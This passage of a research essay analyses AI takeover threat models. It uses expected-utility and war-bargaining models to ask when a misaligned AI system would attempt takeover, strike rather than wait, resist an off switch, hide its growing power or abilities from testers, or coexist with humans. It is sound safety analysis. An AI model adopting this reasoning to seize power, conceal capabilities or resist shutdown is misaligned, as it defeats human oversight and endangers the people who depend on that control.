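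However, the theorem counts possible goals without estimating how likely training is to produce each one. Thorstad makes this objection to an earlier version of the theorem, from 2021, using himself as an example. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but swapping the values he assigns to those two outcomes would make him prefer robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more ways of assigning values that favour crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

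Thorstad also imagines giving an AI system access to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where it counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most ways of assigning utilities to states would make the system prefer to go there. Either we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible system would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

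Turner and Tadepalli's result therefore depends on an assumption about training. The count matters a great deal if training can easily produce many different arrangements of a goal, but much less if it reliably favours a few harmless ones. "Power" in the theorem also means having more options, so Pac-Man can keep power by avoiding a ghost without conquering anything. The result does show that replacing a maximiser with a satisficer need not remove the pull towards keeping options open. Controlled tests of whether models stop at a target can add evidence about the goals that training produces.

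### When an AI system would gamble

Whether an AI system attempts a takeover also depends on what it already has. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, responds to an early account of instrumental convergence by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Shulman argues that the drives Omohundro described are less threatening in an AI system that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such a system is less likely to win, and it also has less reason to fight because it would lose the benefits of cooperation. Its choice depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with the utilities of successful and failed aggression.

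A simple version of this comparison sets the value of a failed takeover at 0. Let *s* be the chance that a takeover succeeds and *U* its payoff. Let *u* be the value of the AI system's present position and *r* the chance that it keeps that position if it cooperates. The system attempts a takeover if:

*s* × *U* > *r* × *u*

Dividing both sides by *U* shows that *s* must be greater than *r* × *u* ÷ *U*. With *u* = 1, the required chances of success are:

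| Payoff from takeover | Secure position (*r* = 0.9) | Insecure position (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| *U* = 1 (sated) | 90% | 30% |
| *U* = 10 | 9% | 3% |
| *U* = 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.03% |

A sated AI system already has everything that a takeover could give it, except security. If it is 90% sure of keeping its position, it won't attempt a takeover unless it is more than 90% sure of succeeding. With the same security, a system that values success a thousand times as much as its current position needs only about a one in 1,100 chance, so making its position more secure would hardly restrain it. But if fear of shutdown lowers the sated system's confidence in keeping its position to 30%, it will also attempt a takeover once its chance of success is above 30%.

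Thorstad's objection fits into this rule as an amount subtracted from *U*. Suppose a takeover would bring an AI system 1,000 units of what it wants, but the system also cares about people and counts their disempowerment as a loss of 1,000. The net payoff is 0, so it won't attempt a takeover, however likely it is to succeed. The loss would no longer offset the gain if catastrophic underweighting made the loss too small or rapid swamping made the gain too large.

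Lenient treatment after a failed attempt makes attempts more attractive, even to a system with modest goals. If people respond to failure by putting the system back to work, failure might be worth 0.5 to it instead of 0. A sated system with *r* = 0.9 would then gamble if its chance of success were above 80%, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Shulman suggests that if nobody can make AI systems reliably safe, developers could reduce the risk by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what the systems would gain from cooperation and from successful aggression. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* develops a similar idea. If an AI system wants a high score, for example, its developers could give it one as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Suppose this gives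 the system 99% of the value of the best outcome it could seize. It would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep giving it high scores. At 90% confidence the threshold is about 89%, and at 30% confidence it is about 30%.

One difficulty is that an AI system may have several goals. Suppose 99% of the weight in its utility function is on a sated goal worth 1 whether or not it takes over, and 1% is on an open-ended goal worth 1 now and 1,000 after a takeover. A successful takeover is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. With *r* = 0.9, the system would attempt a takeover with just over an 8% chance of success, even though its main goal is already satisfied. Redwood Research warns that once an AI system's easily satisfied preferences are met, its ambitious ones could even direct most of what it does, although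 the satisfied preferences would still make it reluctant to get caught.

A satiable goal is much safer if it has a short horizon than if it lasts indefinitely, because the risk of being shut down accumulates over time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that people will shut an AI system down. A system that needs one more week to finish a calculation has a 99% chance of finishing. A system that wants to protect one small archive for two years has only a 35% chance of lasting that long (0.99¹⁰⁴). The archive may need very few resources, but the second system would have a reason to gamble for control at odds that the first would reject.

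A limited goal restrains an AI system only while the system believes its present position is secure. Developers could raise this perceived security, *r*, with deals that the system trusts, but they would also need the power to shut it down if it misbehaved. Even this restraint could fail if the system became much stronger. A system whose goal was already met would attack from a position it thought was 90% secure if it was 95% sure of winning, even though it would gain only five percentage points of security.

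## Arguments about timing: whether attempts would come early and fail visibly

An AI system that waits to try to take power until it is 95% sure of winning will probably win, but one that tries when it is only 5% sure will probably fail, and people will probably see it fail. If misaligned systems tend to try too early, people would get a series of warning shots from weak systems before they faced a strong one.

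Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems' attempts to seek power would come early and fail visibly. Weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when people will catch them, so they are more likely to misbehave where someone can stop them. Developers may also provoke such behaviour deliberately in a contained environment. Carlsmith would rather have these warnings early, because researchers would then have longer to work out what went wrong before systems become more capable.

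### The worst forecaster goes first

Early failures could happen even if most misaligned systems were careful. The blogger titotal argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) that if many AI systems are plotting takeovers, the first to attack will probably be one that badly overestimates its chances. The principle is named after a player in a well-known video of the online game World of Warcraft, who charges in while his team is still planning an attack and gets them all killed.

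In a simple simulation by titotal, 1,000 misaligned systems each estimate how many years they must prepare to have, say, an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two, so most of the systems are roughly right. But the system with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years. With only ten systems, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years. With three, there is a decent chance that the first attacker is ready.

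In a second version of the simulation, developers release better systems over five years. The preparation a system needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature, because the systems with the least accurate estimates were released first.

The result can reverse if a takeover is hard enough. When the simulated releases were spread over 50 years, the preparation time started at 100 years, and the errors were fairly small, even the overconfident early systems planned for so long that later, more accurate ones overtook them. When the preparation time started at 70 years instead, the first attack was premature again. The principle therefore holds only if weak systems think they are close to being able to win.

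A clever system could also wait longer because it knows that overconfident systems attack first. The post replies that some systems might wait until they were almost certain of success, but that there is no reason to expect all of them to.

### Many systems or many copies

Suppose there are 200 AI systems, each with a 1% chance of making a premature attempt. If they are independent, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If they are perfectly correlated, like the agents with a shared flaw at the 1,000 firms, the chance of any attempt is 1%.

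The true chance is probably somewhere in between. If the 200 systems were copies of five independent models, and all the copies of a model behaved alike, the chance of a warning would be about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). Real copies would behave less alike, because they would have different instructions and opportunities.

Evan Hubinger, in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, expects advanced systems to be very similar, because most organisations would use an existing model rather than pay far more to train their own. Competitors would also copy a method that had already worked, and early systems would help to build later ones. If the first advanced system were deceptive and its developers missed this, its copies could wait and then act against people at the same time.

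A commenter on the post objected that developers fine-tune the same model for very different tasks, which could give the systems different goals. The commenter added that humans are also very alike but often fail to cooperate, and that researchers could still catch a system deceiving them in a laboratory, however similar the systems are. Hubinger would not count that as a warning shot, since he had in mind a deployed system that causes real harm, so they disagreed partly about what counts as a warning.

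### When bad behaviour becomes rarer

Carlsmith expects warnings to become rarer as AI systems become more capable, whether or not developers get better at giving them the right goals. More capable systems can better predict what people want to see and which attempts to gain power people would stop. In a footnote, he suggests that the awareness a system needs to see the benefits of power may be very similar to the awareness it needs to avoid getting caught. If so, the period in which systems seek power and visibly fail could be very short, or never happen, even if capabilities grew gradually.

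Another comment on Hubinger's post distinguishes the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would work. Even if all three improved smoothly, AI systems' first takeover attempt might succeed if they became good at deception and at judging their chances before they were able to take over. The commenter compares them to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until they are strong enough to win.

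The reply was that AI systems would also deceive people for smaller gains. If a system tricked a chief executive into handing over the company's money, people would have a warning even though the system hadn't tried to take over the world. This seems right, so visible thefts and frauds are a safer prediction than visible failed takeovers.

Fewer warnings can also look like success. Suppose people think it equally likely that developers have fixed their AI systems and that the systems have learned to hide misbehavior. If the chance of a year without incidents is 90% for fixed systems and 80% for hiding ones, such a year raises the probability that the systems are fixed only from 50% to 53%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success could make governments and AI companies complacent. Carlsmith adds that people might decide the earlier systems had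 misbehaved because they weren't intelligent enough, which would make more capable systems seem safer.

Detection can improve too, as Carlsmith acknowledges. If better monitoring cut the chance that hiding systems would go a year without a detected incident from 80% to 20%, such a year would raise the probability of a real fix to 82%. The absence of detected incidents is therefore good evidence of a fix only if people would probably have noticed any that occurred.

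### Strike or wait

A patient AI system can benefit from its patience only if it is still running when its chance comes. Let *p*₁ be its chance of success now, *p*₂ its chance later, and *q* the probability that it will still be in place by then. If a successful takeover is worth 1, and failure and replacement are both worth 0, the system should strike now if:

*p*₁ > *q* × *p*₂

Suppose it has a 5% chance now and would have a 40% chance later:

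| Chance of still being in place (*q*) | Value of waiting (*q* × 40%) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Strike now |
| 12.5% | 5% | Either |
| 50% | 20% | Wait |
| 90% | 36% | Wait |

This rule concerns only when to strike, and a takeover must still be worth more to the system than cooperation. The rule also allows for failed attempts. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) instead models an AI system that weighs the risk of shutdown against the drawbacks of confronting people, and assumes that a confrontation always succeeds.

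Frequent model replacement makes early attempts more attractive. If a model has a 50% chance of being replaced every six months, waiting six months improves its odds only if its chance of success more than doubles in that time. That chance might grow as people give the model more access, or shrink as defences improve. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a model might make a clumsy or partial attempt if it expects its values to change before it is capable of a takeover. The post adds that a model could be excellent at one part of a takeover and fail at another.

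Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, was more doubtful. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked LessWrong readers for events that would change the minds of more than half the people sceptical about existential risk from AI. He thought there was only a narrow range between systems too weak to frighten people and systems too strong to fail, and that a system in this range would probably wait. His own answer was a system that had little to gain from waiting, tried to escape and conquer with a 1% chance of success, and got part of the way before failing. He gave something like this about a 5% chance.

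Under the strike-or-wait rule, if waiting would give such a system a 40% chance of success, it would strike now with a 1% chance only if it had less than a 2.5% chance of still being in place later. A model due for retirement next week might be in that position, but most models in regular use would not.

Replacement might also be worth more than 0 to the system. Hubinger argues that a deceptive system loses less by being replaced if its successor will probably have similar goals. Suppose the successor would have a 30% chance of achieving the present system's goals. Even with *q* at 10%, waiting is then worth 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.31, far more than the 0.05 from striking now. A system would therefore have less reason to strike now if it faced a minor update than if it faced replacement by a model with quite different training.

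Developers could also offer a weak system a better option than a takeover attempt that would probably fail. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. If a system trusted the developers and valued their offer at 10% of a successful takeover, it would prefer the deal to attacking now with a 5% chance of success or waiting for an expected 4% chance, and the developers would get their warning without an attack. But a system with a good chance of winning would probably refuse, so deals are most likely to reveal the least dangerous systems.

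One failed attack could also provoke others. The Leeroy Jenkins post suggests that the remaining misaligned systems might become desperate if they expected a security crackdown. In the example above, a crackdown that cut *q* from 50% to 10% would make waiting worth 4% instead of 20%, so systems that had been waiting would attack even with a 5% chance of success.

More attempts would mean more warnings, but each would also give an AI system another chance to succeed, so visible failure is much more reassuring if people act on it. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64%. If people learned enough from the first failure to cut the chance for each of the other 19 to 0.5%, the overall chance would fall to about 14%.

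### What an early failure would look like

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, doubts that people would recognise these early failures as warnings. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, he argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It plainly couldn't carry out its threats, so people found them funny and made jokes and songs about them. The developers patched the behaviour, and people got used to it.

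Branwen compares this to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. We laugh because nearly all children grow up to be decent adults, but we have no such assurance about AI systems. He also points out that after a near miss, some people see how close they came to disaster, while others conclude that the danger was exaggerated because nothing bad happened.

This argument works best for failures that do no harm. The Leeroy Jenkins post imagines an AI system that secretly builds a biological factory under a car plant and kills several people to cover it up, a failure nobody would dismiss as harmless. Its author accepts that one laughable attack might make people complacent, but thinks they would stop laughing after a series of increasingly competent attacks.

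People might draw the wrong lesson even from a deadly failure. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any warning would almost have to come from a much less intelligent system, and people might not take it as evidence about superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent system would have seen through it.

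One commenter replying to Kokotajlo's question expects plenty of smaller failures, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. People would work hard to fix these problems because such failures would make AI less useful. The commenter thinks people would probably eliminate the obvious failures gradually, until the only dangerous systems left were patient and treacherous. By then people would have seen many AI systems misbehave, but they would have to infer from those cases that systems that seemed well behaved might also be dangerous.

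## Models of conflict: why a limited gain may not stay limited

Some attempts to gain power might neither fail nor succeed outright. Suppose the AI system that took over the port is still there a month later. People know about it, but if they try to remove it, it could wreck the cranes and hold up food imports. It offers a deal in which it runs the port well, keeps the profits and takes nothing else. The outcome is bounded if both sides accept the deal and it lasts.

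There are several reasons to doubt that such a deal would last. The system could reinvest its profits and be much stronger in a year. It would suspect people of planning a raid, and they would suspect it of planning to take another port. Nobody could make it keep its promise once it was stronger. Political scientists have studied similar problems between states for decades, and their models help show when the deal could survive.

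### Why rational enemies fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 0.1. War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might still fail to find or keep such a deal.

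One is hidden information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff or keep them secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved, but they couldn't prove it without weakening their plan of attack. If we put the Russian estimate at 95% and each side's losses from fighting at 0.1 of what was at stake, Russia expected 0.85 from war and Japan expected 0.4. These add up to more than 1, so no split could have satisfied both.

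The other answer is a commitment problem, in which a party can't credibly promise that it will keep a deal after it grows stronger. This can cause a war even if both sides know exactly how strong they are. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that several such problems share one cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

### A promise the AI system would break

Suppose humans and an AI system divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both, and damage from the fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Humans would win a first-period fight with probability 0.8, so their expected payoff from fighting then is 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4.

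In peace, the AI system can offer humans at most the whole prize in the first period. In the second period, it will accept no less than it could get by fighting then. If its odds of winning have risen from 0.2 to 0.8, it could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for humans. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to humans, which is less than they expect from fighting now, so they fight.

| AI system's odds in the second period | Most that peace offers humans | Fighting now | Result |
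|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1.4 | A deal exists |
| 0.7 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1.4 | Humans are indifferent |
| 0.8 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1.4 | Humans fight now |

The AI system expects only 2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.2 from the war in the last row, and both sides would do better under a deal that gave humans 1.5 and the system 0.5. The system would be willing to promise this. But even if humans took the whole prize in the first period, the system would have to accept 0.5 in the second, when it could get 0.7 by fighting. Humans can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise.

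Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than peace would save. In the last row, the AI system could secure 0.2 by fighting now and 0.7 by fighting later, a gain of 0.5. Peace would save only 0.4, the two sides' combined losses from war. If the system's odds rise only to 0.5, the gain is 0.2 and a deal is possible.

A longer future makes peace harder to keep. Suppose the AI system's odds rise to 0.5 after the first period and stay there, but there are five periods instead of two. Fighting now is worth 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 to humans, and peace is worth at most 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. Humans would no longer accept the deal in the first row, because they would have to live with their weaker position for longer.

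Wars of this kind are preventive because the declining side attacks before its rival grows stronger. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is a more limited example.

### When the AI system attacks first

An AI system could also be the side that expects to decline. Suppose its chance of winning a fight is 0.7 today, and humans want to install an off switch that would cut it to 0. Fighting now is worth 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2 to the system. If it accepts the switch, it can get at most 1 in the first period and 0.1 in the second, since humans could then secure 0.9 by force. That total of 1.1 is less than 1.2, so it would fight. A system whose chance of winning was only 0.2 would expect 0.2 from fighting, so a small concession from humans could secure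 its agreement. People should therefore try to agree on limits while the system is still weak.

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI system might attack people deliberately because it sees them as a threat to its existence. They usually imagine a system that causes a catastrophe while carrying out its assigned objective.

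Fear can cause a war even if neither side expects a long-term change in power. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would like best of all to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Now suppose an AI system wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.3 if humans do. If the prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, the AI will attack unless it gets at least 0.5 from peace, and humans will attack unless they get at least 0.6. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so no peaceful split can give both sides enough to keep them from attacking.

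Surprise could matter a great deal in a conflict with an AI system, because engineers might win at once if they cut the power before the system had copied itself. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to cause a war on its own, since European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such an advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

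### Losing ground without a war

People might also let an AI system grow more powerful without ever fighting it. Powell describes another model by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession changes the odds only slightly, the state that is losing ground never fights, even early on, before it becomes too weak. This is because the stronger state always asks for just enough to leave its rival indifferent between fighting and giving in.

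War becomes possible when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, makes the opponent's chance of winning jump. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the benefits, fighting is certain only if the jump is at least *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. Powell considers a jump that large less plausible than a small one.

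An AI system that asked for one more warehouse at a time might therefore get the whole coast without a fight. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that a peaceful agreement can even leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. So peace does not show that an AI system's gains have stayed limited.

### Why conflict with AI might be harder to avoid

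*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein's 2026 article in *AI & Society*, applies this theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. It leaves out much stronger systems, which would have little reason to bargain. Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's causes of war would be unusually severe.

Each side could easily misjudge the other's strength. There has never been a war between humans and AI systems, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. Goldstein accepts that this uncertainty alone wouldn't cause a war, since both sides might be uncertain in the same way and still agree on the odds. But the two sides might analyse the evidence differently, and people who think AI systems will always be docile might put their own chance of victory at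 100%.

People can run copies of an AI model in a laboratory and see what it does, an advantage that generals facing a foreign army lack. This helps much less if the model can hide its abilities during the test.

Power might also shift unusually fast. Goldstein points out that AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and could help to build better AI systems. Some of the most important disputes would be about power itself, such as whether an AI system may improve itself or whether people may keep an off switch. Any compromise on these would change the balance of power, and so change the terms each side could get in the next compromise.

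If fighting did start, it might be harder to limit than a war between states. Goldstein models this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit itself only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

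States often keep conflicts limited by observing obvious dividing lines, such as coastlines, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the rule against using nuclear weapons. These lines work partly because both sides have something similar to lose. An AI system may have no cities or civilians to lose. Its data centres may also be inside human cities, which would make it difficult to attack the system without harming the people around it.

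Goldstein makes a good case that the usual causes of war would be present, but doesn't estimate how often they would lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. These models are better at comparing situations than at predicting whether people would fight the AI system at the port.

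### When trust breaks down

In the bargaining models, the two sides can divide the prize in many ways. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, from January 2026, allows each side only two choices. An AI system can cooperate or fight, and a human authority can trust it or shut it down first.

The AI system earns a reward of 1 per step while it is running. It multiplies rewards by a discount factor *γ* for each step it has to wait, and it faces a probability *p* of shutdown at each step. Fighting costs it *C* once and removes the risk of shutdown forever:

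Value of cooperating = 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

Value of fighting = *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − *C*

With *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 and fighting is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI system fights if the cost *C* is less than about 49 steps' reward. With *γ* = 0.9 and *p* = 10%, it fights only if *C* is below about 3.7. A system with *γ* = 0.5 discounts the future so heavily that, at *p* = 50%, it wouldn't fight even if *C* were zero.

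According to the main theorem, peace is stable only if the AI system would lose by fighting. If it would gain, the human authority would expect an attack and shut it down first. Fear of an attack also makes one more likely. If suspicious humans raised the chance of shutdown from 1% to 10% per step in the first example, cooperating would be worth only about 9 to the system, so it would have a much stronger reason to fight.

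The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that fighting always succeeds. If fighting worked only half the time and failure were worth 0, it would be worth 49.5 − *C* in the first example, and the AI system would prefer to cooperate even if *C* were 0. In the paper's table of payoffs, humans do better by trusting a system that cooperates, and they shut it down first only because they expect it to fight. Shutting it down first therefore doesn't fit the paper's description of it as a "dominant" strategy, one that is best whatever the system does.

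The two sides also can't bargain in the model. The AI system would have no reason to fight if there were no risk of shutdown, but humans can't offer to reduce that risk in return for limits on what the system controls. The model therefore shows how distrust can destroy peace when neither side can offer better terms, which is a narrower result than the theorem suggests.

### "Humanity" and "the AI"

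These models treat humanity as a single actor, but a war's losses and benefits may fall on different people. In the two-period example, humanity as a whole gains 0.1 by fighting now. Suppose one country would receive a quarter of whatever humans keep but bear all of humanity's losses from the war. Fighting would be worth (0.25 × 1.6) − 0.2 = 0.2 to that country, and peace would be worth up to 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.325. It would rather wait. Every other country might do the same, and the AI system would grow stronger in the meantime.

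Division can also cause wars that a united humanity would avoid. An AI system that made a deal with one government would still risk attack by another. Powell describes a similar problem within states, where rival factions that can't trust each other to share power may start a war that a united state would have avoided. AI systems could be divided too, so a promise from the system at the port would not bind a different system at the next port.

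Escalation doesn't always favour the AI system either. In the two-period example, humans start the war because they are strong, and they win four times out of five. A limited gain can therefore be unstable in that people are likely to take it back, although bystanders might suffer badly in the process. The AI system has the most to lose from an early war, so it has a strong reason to hide how fast it is growing, because people can't fight a preventive war against a rise they don't see.

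### What would damp escalation

Slower growth in an AI system's power can help prevent a war because people have time to benefit from peace before the balance changes. Suppose the two-period example lasted eight periods. Fighting at the start would be worth 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 to humans. If the system's odds of winning jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 after the first period, peace would be worth at most 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so humans would fight. If the odds rose by 0.1 per period instead, peace could be worth up to 6.0, and a peaceful deal would be possible. But the system could still demand 0.7 of the prize in the last period, so slow growth could prevent a war without keeping the system's gains small.

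If both sides can observe each other's strength, they are less likely to fight because one misjudged the other. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. But better information can reveal that no acceptable deal exists. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 partly because it had become more confident about what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to give it to him. Similarly, people who learned that the AI system at the port wanted every port might attack sooner.

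Uncertainty about the future can even prevent conflict. Suppose humans in the original two-period example think there is a 50% chance that the AI system's odds will rise to 0.8 and a 50% chance that they will stay at 0.2. Peace could then be worth 1 + (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 1.6 to them, more than the 1.4 they would get from fighting now.

Credible limits could solve the commitment problem directly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It could arrange to face a heavy penalty if it broke its promise, or make an attack very difficult or impossible. They warn that the gains from breaking the promise could far exceed any penalty, and that a country's intentions could change once it had much more power.

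Both warnings apply to an AI system. In the original example, humans would accept peace if the system left them slightly more than 0.4 in the second period. The system could get 0.7 by fighting, so a penalty of slightly more than 0.1 for breaking the deal would be enough. But the system would have to lose that amount even if it won the war, so a deposit in a bank it could then seize would be useless. Its developers might also replace it with a model that had never agreed to the deal. A physical limit, such as human control of the only supply of replacement chips, would work whichever model was running the port, but only until the system could make its own chips.

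## Models of coexistence: when humans and a misaligned AI could share power

The deal at the port would leave people sharing power with an AI system because removing it would be too damaging. Carlsmith briefly considers larger versions of such a deal. A misaligned system might have hidden so many copies of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Or it might control weapons that would make a war ruinous for everyone. People might then let it keep what it had taken, perhaps within agreed limits. Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be "quite dire", and he doubts the arrangement would last.

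Others are more hopeful, arguing that an AI system could gain more from trading with people than from fighting them, or that a system strong enough to win would have little reason to fight.

### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that today's law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. A company owns its AI systems and can replace them. If a system's goals overlap 40% with the company's, the company will prefer a replacement whose goals overlap 80%, and the system has reason to prevent the replacement. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

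Suppose humans and a misaligned AI each get 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to change this, because it already expects people to shut it down.

A legal right not to be shut down would not necessarily secure peace. Suppose the right moves a payoff of 1.5 from humans to the AI system whenever there is peace. The system then gets 4.5 from peace and has no reason to attack peaceful humans, but humans get only 1.5 and have an even stronger reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein describe such rights as roughly zero-sum and doubt that people could credibly promise to respect them as AI systems became more capable.

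They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts could not enforce a contract not to destroy the other side, since the destroyed side could not sue, but they could enforce small contracts, such as one that gives a system computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. If a long series of these trades raised each side's payoff from peace by 2, to 5, peace would be worth more than attacking a peaceful partner, which would still be worth 4.

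Peace in this example would still require some trust, because a side that expects an attack does better to fight back. The trades would also have to be worth more than 1 to each side, so each must continue to have something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for longer than many people expect. Even an AI system that was better than people at everything might pay them to do some jobs, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. But Mohseni points out that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

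### Easier to harm, but less worth harming

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports similar legal rights for AIs. In the comments, he responds to the case of an AI system that needs nothing from humans, arguing that as people lose influence they become easier to harm, but there is also less to gain from harming them. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. If they controlled the world's major governments, people who hated their policies might have a reason to.

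He accepts that people kill many wild animals without seeing them as a threat, for example by clearing forests, but he doubts that AI systems would treat us the same way. The comparison is still worrying, because a system that ignored people completely could still have a use for the land they live on.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that wherever the law draws the line, a system that wants something illegal will look for ways to get it. He imagines an AI system that could double its wealth if a pandemic killed the people who were managing their side of a contract badly. Even with a 40% chance of getting caught, it might start one. Fearon's theory implies that both sides would prefer some deal to a pandemic, but the deal here is extortion, and the system could demand more five minutes later. As people became weaker, the terms would get worse, until AI systems offered them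 a painless death if they didn't resist, which would still be better for both sides than a war.

Byrnes also thinks that human laws work largely because nearly everyone cares about fitting in. A country can rely on its police and judges if 99% of them want to follow the rules, but not if 99% would break them whenever they would benefit. Barnett thinks people mostly follow rules because cheating tends to fail, and that societies change the rules when it starts to succeed. This is plausible for cheating at school, where a late correction does little harm, but less reassuring for a pandemic, where a late correction could do much more.

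Barnett replied that extortion might happen, but that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed. He expected AI systems to create so much wealth that even a poor deal could give people a comfortable retirement, though he said he had not fully defended this view. The economist Robin Hanson hoped for something similar in his 2009 post *Prefer law to values*. As Mohseni summarises it, Hanson argued that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own.

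Humans could be disempowered even in a comfortable retirement. If they can't vote, strike or change the terms of their pension, they have lost the ability to shape what happens to them, however generous the pension is.

### Better than no deal, worse than before AI

Mohseni asks when people would be at least as well off as they were before AI. He uses the biologists' word "mutualism" for a relationship in which both sides do better than they would without each other. In his model, humans and an AI system divide one unit of resources, and the result depends on these quantities:

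| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | Humans' share of the resources |
| *x̄* | The share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going |
| *x*ₕ | The share that makes humans as well off as before AI |
| *θ* | The AI system's independence: the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help |
| *κ* | Its capability: how much it achieves with each unit of resources |
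| *δ* | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| *γ* | The fraction of its potential output that the AI system loses if bargaining fails |
| *α* | Its alignment: how much weight it gives to the human payoff, from 0 to 1 |

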